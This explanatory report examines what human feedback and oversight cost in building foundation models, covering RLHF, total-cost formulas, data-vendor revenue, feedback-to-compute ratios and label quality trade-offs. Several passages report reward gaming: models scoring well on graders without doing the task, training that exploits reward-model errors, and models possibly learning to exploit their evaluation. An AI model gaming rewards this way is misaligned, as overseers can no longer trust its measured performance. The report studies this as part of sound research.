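# The cost of human feedback and oversight in developing foundation models: economic models and their assumptions

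## Human feedback, correction and oversight: who does the work and who pays

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, such as answering questions, writing code or scoring essays. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. Computers do most of the work of building one, but people write example answers, pick the better of two outputs, draw up grading criteria, and review what the model produces once it is in use. Human feedback is any human judgment that a developer uses to train a model. Oversight is a wider term for checking what a model does, in training or in use, with the power to correct or stop it.

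Human feedback, correction and oversight take people's time and usually cost money. Economic models of this work are meant to estimate how its cost compares with the cost of computing, how many judgments are worth buying, and whether users could supply corrections almost free. Understanding these models requires knowing when people make judgments and who bears the cost each time.

### Where people judge outputs

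In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict existing text or other data. Nobody needs to grade its outputs, because the next word of the document is the right answer.

In the next stage, post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour, drawing on several forms of human judgment. The oldest is the demonstration, in which a person writes the answer the model should give. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. They wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing outputs for about 33,000. The rankings gave the developer pairwise comparisons, which record which of two outputs a person prefers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that comparisons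 are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

With newer forms of feedback, people spend less of their effort judging individual outputs. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to a prompt. In one example Lambert reproduces, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts, and the rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period. A second model can then grade any number of answers against the rubric, which is often drafted by a model too. Ordinary software grades tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a set of tests.

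Developers also buy simulated task environments, which are working copies of websites, spreadsheets or other software where a model can practise. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the business for the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates. Their interviewees said one task, with its grader, usually costs $200 to $2,000. Much of the labour goes into the grader, which builders revise many times because models find ways to score well without doing the task. The human judgment built into the grader is expensive, but the developer can reuse it on thousands of attempts.

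After deployment, people judge outputs as they use them. Some of this is formal review, as when a testing company sends a share of machine-scored essays to a human reader. Users also give feedback incidentally when they press a thumbs-down button, choose between two answers, or rewrite a paragraph before sending it. Whether such signals are used to train later models depends on the product, as Lambert notes, since some developers use them only to compare models.

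A user can look at every output but check very little, so acceptance does not prove that an output is correct. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026), a simulation study of employees who supervise AI agents, separates acceptance (a) from externally verified success (y), both coded as 0 or 1. It defines a shipped defect as d = a(1 − y), which is 1 when the employee accepts a faulty result and 0 otherwise.

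### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using human judgments to train a model. The version below follows the formal account in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), with sampling and judging written as separate steps.

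1. Sample outputs. The developer takes a model that has already gone through pretraining, and usually some training on demonstrations, and has it produce two or more outputs for each of many prompts.
2. Collect comparisons. People read the outputs and mark which they prefer.
3. Fit a reward model. This is a second model, which learns to predict how people would rate an output. It gives each output a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they match the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73%.
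4. Train against the reward model. The original model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model so that its average score rises. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

People appear only in the second step. After that, the reward model stands in for them, and the developer pays for computing. In the InstructGPT project, the fourth step used 31,000 prompts without any human labels. This substitution makes RLHF affordable, but errors in the comparisons carry over into everything the reward model scores. The formal account assumes a person with consistent desires, but the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons went to just one labeller because of cost.

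These steps took little computing. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for training their largest model on demonstrations and 60 for the reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, the model they started from. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second.) But *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that such figures compare only computing and leave out what the developer paid for human labels. A calculation of total cost must include that spending separately.

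### Four payers

The developer who hires annotators is the most visible payer. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Developers often buy through specialist vendors, and Lambert says a small contract costs about $500,000, with data delivered over six weeks. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never reaches a final model, because early batches are poor or the buyer's training systems are not ready.

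A developer can instead buy computing for AI feedback, in which a model judges outputs in place of a person, and most of the payment then goes to the owners of the chips. Lambert gives a price below one cent per judgment. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of each preference pair at one to two cents, including generating the text as well as judging it, against an estimated $1.30 for a human example. Some human work remains, as in Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic introduced for its Claude models, where people write a set of principles and a model applies them.

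The third payer is the firm that deploys a model and is responsible for what the model does. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) estimates a yearly budget for a company that runs 500 software components with AI agents. Computing accounts for 7% of the €450,222 total, two full-time governance staff for 60%, and monitoring software for the rest. The inputs are assumptions, so the percentages are weak evidence about real firms. But the budget does show that computing may be a minor expense for a company that needs even two people to oversee its systems.

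Finally, users bear a cost when they spend time correcting the model, which is easy to leave out because no invoice records it. In *From Efficiency to Sufficiency*, a framework for costing automated essay scoring, Gui (2026) values 36 seconds of work at $0.50 and six minutes at $5, based on a rate of $50 an hour. At that rate, a user who spends six minutes repairing an answer that cost the developer a few cents to generate bears nearly all of the expense of getting it right.

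A system that saves money for one payer may shift costs to another. Gui compares two hypothetical essay-scoring systems. System A costs $0.01 per essay in computing, but its scores are unstable, and human readers must review 20% of them at $0.50 each. System B costs $0.05 in computing and needs review for only 5%. Including review, A costs $0.11 per essay and B costs $0.075. If a vendor pays only for the computing and a school system pays for the readers, the vendor would save money by choosing A, but the school system would pay more.

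Casper and colleagues warn that limited budgets also push companies to use free feedback from their products' users as training data, at the risk that it is biased or deliberately corrupted. The developer spends less, and users do some of the work it would otherwise have paid for.

### Fixed cost, variable cost and the total

A fixed cost stays the same however much people use the model, while a variable cost grows with each use. Training is the standard example of a fixed cost, because a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as it likes. Epoch AI calls this "train once, deploy many". A developer may train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, but each running copy needs only a few dozen. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) divides the training cost T over n deployments, so each one carries T/n plus a running cost M per unit of time. Increasing n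 shrinks T/n towards zero but doesn't reduce M.

Feedback that a developer buys for training is a fixed cost, while checking outputs in use is a variable cost, because each new output may contain a new error no matter how many earlier ones were correct.

The division is not exact. A "fixed" cost is one that does not depend on the number of uses within a stated period. Comparisons work best when they concern outputs of the model in training or a closely related model, so a developer has to buy many of them again for each new generation of models. Simulated websites stay useful longer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that they often cost about $20,000 each and that laboratories reuse them for later models.

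*Explain Your Code* (2026) reports the one-time and running costs of an AI system that examined students over 546 sittings. Building it took about 80 hours of work and $153 in model fees. Running it took $747 in model fees, $198 in cloud services and roughly 40 hours of a teaching assistant's time, as the assistant recalled. At any wage above about $24 an hour, those 40 hours cost more than the $945 spent on running the model and cloud services.

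Put together, these pieces give an identity for the total cost of a model over some period:

total cost = pretraining + post-training compute + (number of judgments × cost per judgment) + uses × (computing per use + share checked × cost per check)

The total cost is C = P + T + J·c + N·(m + s·k), where P is the cost of pretraining and T the cost of post-training compute. J is the number of judgments the developer buys for training, and c is the average price of one, whether it comes from a person, a model or a task with an automatic grader. N is the number of uses, m the computing cost of each, s the share of outputs that somebody checks, and k the cost of one check, including the checker's time. The formula counts these costs regardless of who pays them. It leaves out the damage from unchecked errors, which needs to be treated separately.

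Suppose a firm adapts an openly available model to answer customers' questions. Another developer paid for pretraining, so P is zero on this firm's books. The firm spends $5,000 on post-training compute and buys 20,000 human judgments at $1.50 each, or $30,000 in all. Computing costs $0.01 per answer. Staff check 5% of answers at $1 per check, which adds an average of $0.05 per answer. These figures are invented.

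| Uses | Post-training compute | Feedback | Computing in use | Checking | Total | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $100 | $500 | $35,600 | $3.56 |
| 600,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 | $71,000 | $0.12 |
| 10,000,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $635,000 | $0.06 |

At 10,000 uses, feedback makes up 84% of the total and checking about 1%. The two are equal at 600,000 uses ($30,000 divided by $0.05). At ten million uses, checking makes up 79% and feedback less than 5%. If a developer pretrained its own frontier model, P would be far larger than everything else in the first row, but the last two columns would still move in the same direction as use grew.

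The terms also affect one another, since a developer may buy more feedback in order to check less. In Gui's extension of the essay-scoring example, system A needs 2,000 human-scored essays for training and system B needs 8,000. At $3 each, B costs $18,000 more before it scores anything. B then saves $0.035 per essay, so it is cheaper overall only above roughly 514,000 essays. The comparison depends on the assumption that B's extra training data goes with its lower review rate, which Gui does not try to demonstrate.

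Reducing the share of work that people check to zero would probably cost more than it saves. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated how accuracy improves with data, training and model size, and found that each further gain costs more than the last. In their model, calibrated on computer-vision tasks, firms often do best to automate only part of the work and keep people for the rest. Wider use favours more accurate systems because more users share the fixed cost, though a small human share typically remains.

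The proportions also change over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates, very roughly, that the computing cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. The price of human labour does not fall comparably. In the customer-service example, one year at that rate would cut computing from $0.01 per answer to between $0.001 and $0.002. If the firm still checked 5% of answers at $1 each, checking would rise from 83% of the variable cost to at least 96%.

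## How feedback costs compare with training costs

The total-cost formula leaves open how large spending on human feedback is beside the other terms. The usual way to find out is to divide what developers pay for feedback by what they pay for training. This is the feedback cost ratio:

feedback cost ratio = F / D

F is spending on human feedback, and D is a stated measure of training cost. Some commentators treat feedback as a cheap item on the bill, while others put it at more than a hundred times the cost of computing. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of D, for which three measures are common:

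- *The final run's computing.* This is the marginal compute cost: the chips and electricity for the run that produced the released model, and nothing else.
- *All research computing.* This adds experiments, trial runs and models that the developer abandoned.
- *Total development cost.* This adds the pay of researchers and engineers.

Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million on feedback, $100 million on its final training run, $300 million on other experiments and $250 million on staff. Feedback spending equals 20% of the cost of the final run, 5% of the cost of all research computing (the final run plus the other experiments) and about 3% of total development cost. These figures are invented, but they show that the same feedback spending can look large or trivial depending on which cost it is compared with.

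In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) broke down the development cost of a few well-known models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The hardware share covers experiments as well as the final run. None of the three categories covers human data bought from outside, so the breakdown does not show how much was spent on feedback. Staff costs, however, are too large to ignore. If computing is 51–71% of development cost, adding staff to the denominator lowers the feedback cost ratio by 29–49%.

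The estimated cost of even a final training run depends on how the hardware is priced. Cottier and colleagues used two methods, one based on the hardware's depreciation and the other on the price of renting the chips in the cloud. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average, which would make the ratio of feedback cost to training cost about half as large.

### Whether training budgets could bear the cost

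When RLHF was still new in commercial products, Hilton (2022) asked in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* how much human feedback developers would need to make models behave as intended. He was unsure whether the amount would rise or fall as models improved. One reader suggested aiming for less than a few hundred hours to keep the extra cost low. Hilton replied that recent uses of RLHF had already taken thousands of hours. He thought it "pretty likely" that developers could pay more than 1% of total training costs, which he expected to buy well over a hundred times as much feedback.

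Hilton gave no wage or training budget, so checking the claim requires assuming both. At $50 an hour, the rate Gui used for essay scoring, 1% of a $100 million budget is $1 million, which buys 20,000 hours of feedback. If the "thousands of hours" that RLHF projects then used means 5,000, that is only four times as much. With a $10 billion budget, 1% buys two million hours, or 400 times as much as those projects used.

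The claim therefore fails at the smaller budget and holds at the larger one. A hundredfold increase on 5,000 hours is 500,000 hours, which costs $25 million at $50 an hour. That is 1% of $2.5 billion, so Hilton's calculation works only for training budgets above that level. At $100 an hour, the threshold doubles to $5 billion. The failure at $100 million does not refute Hilton, because he was writing about the long run and said "upwards of 1%". But a developer with that budget would have had to spend a quarter of it on the hundredfold increase.

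At the scale Hilton described for 2022, feedback was cheap. Five thousand hours at $50 cost $250,000, or 0.25% of a $100 million budget.

His argument also assumed that developers would pay for feedback to keep dangerous systems under control, because people do not want to die. Developers now spend a great deal on human data, but they buy much of it to make models better at law, medicine or programming. Their spending shows that training budgets can cover the cost. It is much weaker evidence that developers would pay as much for safety alone.

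### Vendor revenue and final training runs in 2024

Feedback costs had grown by 2024. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a newsletter article from around the release of Meta's Llama 3.1, put the cost of acquiring data for fine-tuning at $10 million or more, but still called human data potentially cheap compared with chips. At $10 million, the data would cost 10% as much as a $100 million final training run.

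Zhu and Kang reached the opposite conclusion in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, arguing that human data is the main marginal cost of training frontier models. They added up the estimated 2024 revenue of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the combined reported marginal compute costs of leading models released that year, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

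The two totals measure different things. A vendor's revenue includes every project for every client, whether or not the data ends up in a released model. Some of the money pays for evaluation, and some for models that will come out a year later. The totals also cover different companies. Google was a major customer of Scale AI, but none of the six models Zhu and Kang name is Google's, so the numerator includes Google's purchases while the denominator leaves out its training costs.

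Vendor revenue understates spending on feedback because it excludes annotators whom laboratories employ directly. According to Interconnects, Google was already bringing some of this work in-house. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they spend this way, but it would have to be considerable to offset the overstatement from comparing a whole industry's sales with the cost of a few training runs.

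The narrow denominator matters more than any of this. Zhu and Kang say they count only the computing for final runs, not buildings or earlier research. The Information, a technology news site, reported from documents shown to investors that Scale AI's revenue in 2024 was about $870 million, and press reports put Surge AI's at about $1.2 billion. If their combined revenue of about $2.1 billion were the whole labelling total, a ratio of 3.1 would imply that all the final runs together cost about $670 million. Adding another $1.4 billion for experiments across all the developers would then bring the ratio down to one.

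Labelling cost more than all research computing only if final runs took up more than 32% of that computing (1 divided by 3.1). Laboratories seldom publish the split, and Cottier and colleagues note that public data on training expenses is limited. The table below therefore shows results for three assumed splits, using Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1. In the last column, staff are assumed to make up 40% of development cost, near the middle of the range Cottier and colleagues found.

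| Final runs as a share of research computing (assumed) | Feedback ÷ final runs | Feedback ÷ all research computing | Feedback ÷ computing and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 | 1.55 | 0.93 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

If final runs account for a quarter of research computing, the same labelling bill is three times the cost of the final runs but less than half the cost of development. Zhu and Kang's title is right about the marginal compute cost if their revenue estimates are sound, but it could easily mislead a reader who takes "compute" to mean everything a laboratory spends on computing.

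Even in the bottom row, feedback costs 19% as much as computing and staff combined. Leaving it out would be a significant error in any budget, which is a good reason to accept Zhu and Kang's recommendation that organisations tracking the inputs to AI also track human data.

### The claim of 88-fold growth

Zhu and Kang also reported that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the labelling figure largely to Mercor, a start-up whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million, and they do not expect such growth to continue.

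Scale AI's 2023 revenue provides a check, but reports of it conflict. Tech Nuggets with Technology's *Sources* (2024), a blog post relaying a headline from The Information, gives more than $675 million. Asplund, in *Scale at $760M ARR*, estimates annual recurring revenue of $760 million. But a presentation by the investment firm Bond quotes a Scale spokesman as saying that revenue grew 160% in 2024. At that growth rate, if 2024 revenue was $870 million, the 2023 figure was only about $335 million.

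The lower figure for 2023, $335 million, fits the other evidence better than $675 million. Weinberg reports in *Scale AI's Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half* that sales reached almost $400 million in the first half of 2024, nearly four times the figure a year earlier, which implies roughly $100 million in the first half of 2023. A 2023 total of $335 million leaves $235 million for the second half, and half-yearly revenue then rises steadily from $100 million to $235 million, $400 million and $470 million. A total of $675 million would require revenue of $575 million in the second half of 2023 and then a fall to $400 million during a boom. Scale's chief executive also told Fortune (2024) that he expected recurring revenue of $1.4 billion by the end of 2024, with revenue growing 200% a year. If that growth rate applies to recurring revenue, the figure at the end of 2023 was about $470 million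 a year, which matches $235 million in half a year.

The 88-fold growth cannot describe the market as a whole. Multiplying Scale's revenue by 88 gives about $29 billion using the $335 million figure and $59 billion using the $675 million figure, but Scale, Surge and Mercor together took in only about $2.2 billion in 2024, even counting Mercor at its full $100 million. That total is six or seven times Scale's $335 million from the year before, and the market's true growth must be lower because other vendors also had revenue in 2023. Mercor's rise adds only $99 million to total revenue. It can dominate the result only if somebody averages the companies' growth rates, which gives a tiny firm as much weight as a large one. The ratio of 3.1 does not depend on the 88-fold figure, so the error does not affect it.

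### Two projects with an assumed price

Zhu and Kang add two case studies in which the ratio of data cost to computing cost is far higher. The developer of MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, trained it by reinforcement learning on about 140,000 samples, using about $500,000 of computing. At $100 per sample, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, was trained on 600 examples with $360 of computing. Zhu and Kang value the examples at about $60,000, or 167 times the cost of the computing.

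The $100 price is an assumption in both cases. Zhu and Kang say that for MiniMax-M1 it is what a sample would have cost if a person, rather than another model, had labelled it. The $14 million is therefore what a developer might have had to pay, and they do not claim that MiniMax paid it. They point out that even if the price were ten times too high, data would still cost about 3 and 17 times as much as computing in the two cases. That is correct, but the prices in the previous section range from about a cent to $200 or more per item, which is much more than a factor of ten.

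| Price per item | MiniMax-M1: data cost | Ratio to computing | SkyRL-SQL: data cost | Ratio to computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $1,400 | 0.003 | $6 | 0.02 |
| $1 | $140,000 | 0.28 | $600 | 1.7 |
| $10 | $1.4 million | 2.8 | $6,000 | 17 |
| $100 | $14 million | 28 | $60,000 | 167 |

Data and computing would cost the same at about $3.57 per item for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 per item for SkyRL-SQL. If a hard mathematics problem with a verified answer costs more than $3.57 to produce from scratch, data would cost more than computing for MiniMax-M1. A developer that collects existing problems, or has a model write them, may pay less.

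These cases also use an even narrower denominator than the comparison of whole markets. The $360 must cover only the further training of a model somebody else had built, because nobody can pretrain a capable language model for that amount. The $500,000 likewise covers the reinforcement learning but not the earlier pretraining. This is the right comparison for a small team that starts from an openly available model, and data may well be that team's largest expense. A laboratory that trains its own models from scratch has to add the cost of pretraining to the denominator, which lowers both ratios.

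### What the pretraining text would cost

Human work goes into a model's pretraining text as well as its feedback, and developers got most of that text free from the internet. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write that text again.

Kandpal and Raffel estimate what it would cost to pay people to write a model's training data. They assume that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, each word costs about a fifth of a cent, and a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion. They applied this method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and compared the results with training costs estimated with Cottier and colleagues' method. Writing the text would typically have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training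 the model. The multiple was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train.

Both assumptions are meant to keep the estimated cost per word low. Thirty words a minute is a typing speed that leaves no time for thought or research. At these rates, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

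Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is still not a feedback cost ratio. As the "should" in their title indicates, they are arguing about what developers ought to pay, not reporting what developers spend. Some publishers and platforms have signed licensing agreements, but most authors receive nothing.

Replacement cost is also a debatable measure of what authors are owed. Most of them wrote for their own reasons, before anyone thought of training a model on their text, and they still have that text afterwards. Developers who had to pay by the word would also buy fewer words, and Kandpal and Raffel call for research on balancing spending on data against spending on computing. Paying a fair wage for today's datasets would therefore probably cost developers more than a rule that required compensation. At that wage, of ten companies Kandpal and Raffel examined, eight would owe more than 10% of their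 annual revenue for a single dataset, and three would owe more than their entire annual revenue.

This work shows that the ratio of human costs to training costs depends heavily on who gets paid. Human feedback looks like the main human cost of a model because developers deliberately pay for it. If the unpaid writing used in training were also counted, even at the lowest wage, it would usually cost many times as much as the feedback.

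### The feedback bill in 2026

Vendor revenue has grown quickly since Zhu and Kang made their estimate. The table lists recent revenue figures and their sources, though few of the figures come from published accounts. A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and gross revenue includes what a vendor pays its contractors.

| Vendor | Amount | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
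| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Gross revenue, from leaked documents |
| Mercor | $3 billion a year | November 2026 | Gross run rate, claimed by its chief executive |
| Handshake | Over $1 billion a year | 2026 | Gross run rate, from a press report |
| Micro1 | $500 million a year | August 2026 | Gross run rate, from an unnamed source |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Revenue, from a press report |
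| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Revenue, from documents shown to investors |
| Innodata | $90 million | First quarter of 2026 | Revenue, from published results |

The leaked Mercor documents are the most informative because they separate model makers from other customers. The Information reports that about 91% of the $614 million in six-month revenue, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models. The six-month total was 70% higher than revenue for all of 2025. The later claim of $3 billion comes from a social media post by Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, which appears in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. On the day the company announced new funding, he also reported gross sales of $250 million for the latest month.

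The figures for Handshake and Micro1 come from TechCrunch, as reported by Inc. Russia. The Surge figure comes from *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026). Surge is private, so outsiders can do little to check its revenue.

Gross revenue is the right measure of a laboratory's costs because the laboratory pays the whole price, but workers receive only part of it. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Mercor documents, reports that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. At that split, an hour that earns the contractor $50 costs the laboratory about $75. Hilton's 1% of a $100 million budget would then buy about 13,000 hours instead of 20,000.

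Some of the revenue also pays for things other than human judgment. According to Inc. Russia, Micro1 also sells automatically generated data, such as video descriptions, and can sell some of its data to several customers, with gross margins of 80–90% on such ready-made products. Each sale adds to vendor revenue, although the work was done only once. In a post announcing the funding, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. Some apparent spending on human data is therefore spending on computing, which makes the ratio between the two harder to interpret.

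willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* estimates that the whole market spends roughly $7 billion a year on data vendors, excluding laboratories' internal spending, but gives no source. The table's figures add up to about $6.1 billion if Mercor is counted at the $2 billion run rate reported for June and Innodata's quarterly figure is multiplied by four. This sum mixes different years and kinds of revenue, and some of the customers are not laboratories, but it suggests that $7 billion is about right.

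If the industry spends $7 billion a year on human feedback, it has almost certainly passed Hilton's 1%. Seven billion dollars is 1% of $700 billion, and laboratories are very unlikely to spend $700 billion a year on training, even with experiments and staff included. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion each by 2027, so $700 billion would pay for hundreds of them.

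A single contract can also exceed 1% of a training budget. International Business Times Australia's *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins* reports that Innodata, one of the few publicly traded vendors, expected about $51 million in 2026 from one large technology company that had bought nothing from it the year before. That is more than 1% of any training budget below $5.1 billion, and the customer presumably has other suppliers.

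It is much less certain whether the industry still spends more on feedback than on final runs. A year of vendor data costs as much as seven runs at $1 billion each. As a hypothetical example, if laboratories together spent $5 billion a year on final runs, $20 billion on all research computing and $33 billion on research computing and staff combined, vendor data spending would be 1.4, 0.35 and 0.21 times those budgets, respectively. Calculating the real ratios would require a laboratory's own accounts, with research computing separated from the computing that serves customers and purchased data listed separately.

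The ratio of feedback costs to training costs could rise or fall even if data budgets grow as forecast, because computing budgets are growing too. Willdepue expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, which would mean nearly doubling their spending every year from $7 billion in 2026. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of final runs for frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If both rates held for four years, spending on data would grow about 14-fold and the cost of a frontier run about 33-fold, so feedback would become a smaller share of the total cost unless laboratories cut the number of runs.

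## How much human feedback a developer needs to buy

In the total-cost formula, J is the number of judgments a developer buys for training. To choose J, a developer needs to know how much another thousand judgments would improve the model and what the same money would achieve if spent on computing instead. Knowing what developers spend on feedback is not enough to make this choice.

### Reasons to expect less data, or more

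Hilton's *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* argues that the quantity of data matters because it changes how a developer should organise the work. If a few thousand judgments are enough, the developer can scrutinise each one and perhaps consult the public about them. If it needs millions, it has to delegate, which means training raters, controlling quality and guarding against deliberate errors. One reader gave Google's search engine as an example of large-scale delegation, in which thousands of professional raters follow a 200-page handbook that defines a good search result.

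Hilton gives several reasons why developers may need less data over time. Larger models learn a task from fewer examples, especially after pretraining. Developers may also train in many rounds and need very good data only for the last few. And models could do most of the reasoning about which outputs are good for people, leaving less for people to label. In the extreme case, a model already understands how people would evaluate its outputs, and the developer needs only enough data to make that evaluation the model's goal. The goal can be stated very briefly to a model that already understands it, for example as "be intent aligned", which roughly means "try to do what people want".

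One reason to expect the opposite is that rewards carry little information. A 500-word demonstration shows a model what to write at every word, while a comparison of two 500-word answers records only which one a person preferred. Hilton notes that models learning simple video games from rewards alone have needed tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play very well. Those models started from scratch, so their sample counts are a poor guide to how many a pretrained model needs, but they do show that learning from rewards is slow.

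Another reason is that sample efficiency probably has a floor. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, give the standard formula for a model's prediction error after pretraining, which in slightly different letters is:

error = L + A/n^x + B/D^y

Here n is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. As n grows without limit, A/n^x shrinks toward zero but B/D^y stays the same, so beyond some point a larger model cannot make up for missing data. Hilton points out that such formulas do not apply directly to further training of a pretrained model, though he expects some lower limit there too.

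Developers have to specify harder tasks in more detail. A developer that wants a model to draft tax opinions has to convey much more about what good work looks like than one that wants polite answers. Hilton also suggests that developers may choose to use more human data than they strictly need. Teaching a model exactly how people will evaluate it might help it exploit the evaluation, so supervising each task directly may be safer.

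These arguments are more compatible than they seem, because a developer needs little data to get a model to use what it already knows, but much more to teach it something new. The amount needed could therefore fall for everyday requests while rising for specialist work. Hilton was unsure how much data developers will need, but shared one reader's intuition that they will ultimately not need much.

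### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Developers must also decide how good each judgment should be. A budget of $100,000 could buy 100,000 quick judgments at $1 each, 1,000 careful ones at $100 each, or a mixture. Hilton calls the amount of feedback bought at each level of quality a quality-quantity curve. He then asks how likely a model is to behave as intended for a given curve, so that developers can weigh that likelihood against what is feasible.

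Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured a simple version of this trade-off. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions with two possible labels. Good labels were the correct answers and cost a notional $1 each. Cheap labels came from a much smaller model, contained errors and cost $0.10 each. Their basic method trains the model on cheap labels first and then on good ones. The table gives this method's best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three datasets. Including two sample questions with answers in each prompt raised accuracy by up to five points. The last column is calculated from the prices.

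| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Cheap labels as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

A developer with a small budget should spend all of it on cheap labels, because it would buy too few good ones to train the model. Once there are enough cheap labels, more of them add little, and good labels become the better purchase. With a budget of $257, the best policy was to spend about half on each. Each fourfold increase in the budget added ten points of accuracy at first, then seven, then five.

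Mallen and Belrose also found some evidence that larger models need fewer examples. On a set of exam questions, 256 good labels did not reliably bring out what an 8-billion-parameter model knew, but they brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, reached 92% accuracy with only ten examples. Mallen and Belrose call this evidence weak, partly because OpenAI may already have trained GPT-4o-mini in ways that made these questions easy.

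One commenter on Hilton's post pointed out that data does not determine how a model generalises. Many models can fit the same examples equally well but behave differently on new ones. If the better answer in every training pair is also the longer one, a model may learn to write thorough answers or merely long ones. Hilton replied that he was asking only whether the training data favours good behaviour over bad, and did not mean to play down the separate problem of robustness.

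That defence of his definition is fair, but the objection still matters to a developer buying labels. Another 10,000 pairs in which the longer answer is better would not help the model tell length from quality, but a few dozen in which the shorter answer is better might. The number of labels is therefore a poor measure of what a developer has bought. Mallen and Belrose did not test for this problem, because their test questions were much like the training questions.

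### Overoptimising a reward model

The amount of feedback a developer buys also limits how much it can usefully train its model. In RLHF, training against the reward model improves the real quality of outputs at first. Past some point, further training increasingly exploits the reward model's errors, and real quality falls while the predicted reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

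Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Paying people to judge the outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a substitute for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. One method of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. For that method, true quality R followed this formula:

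R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the damage grows with distance. Quality reaches its peak of α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

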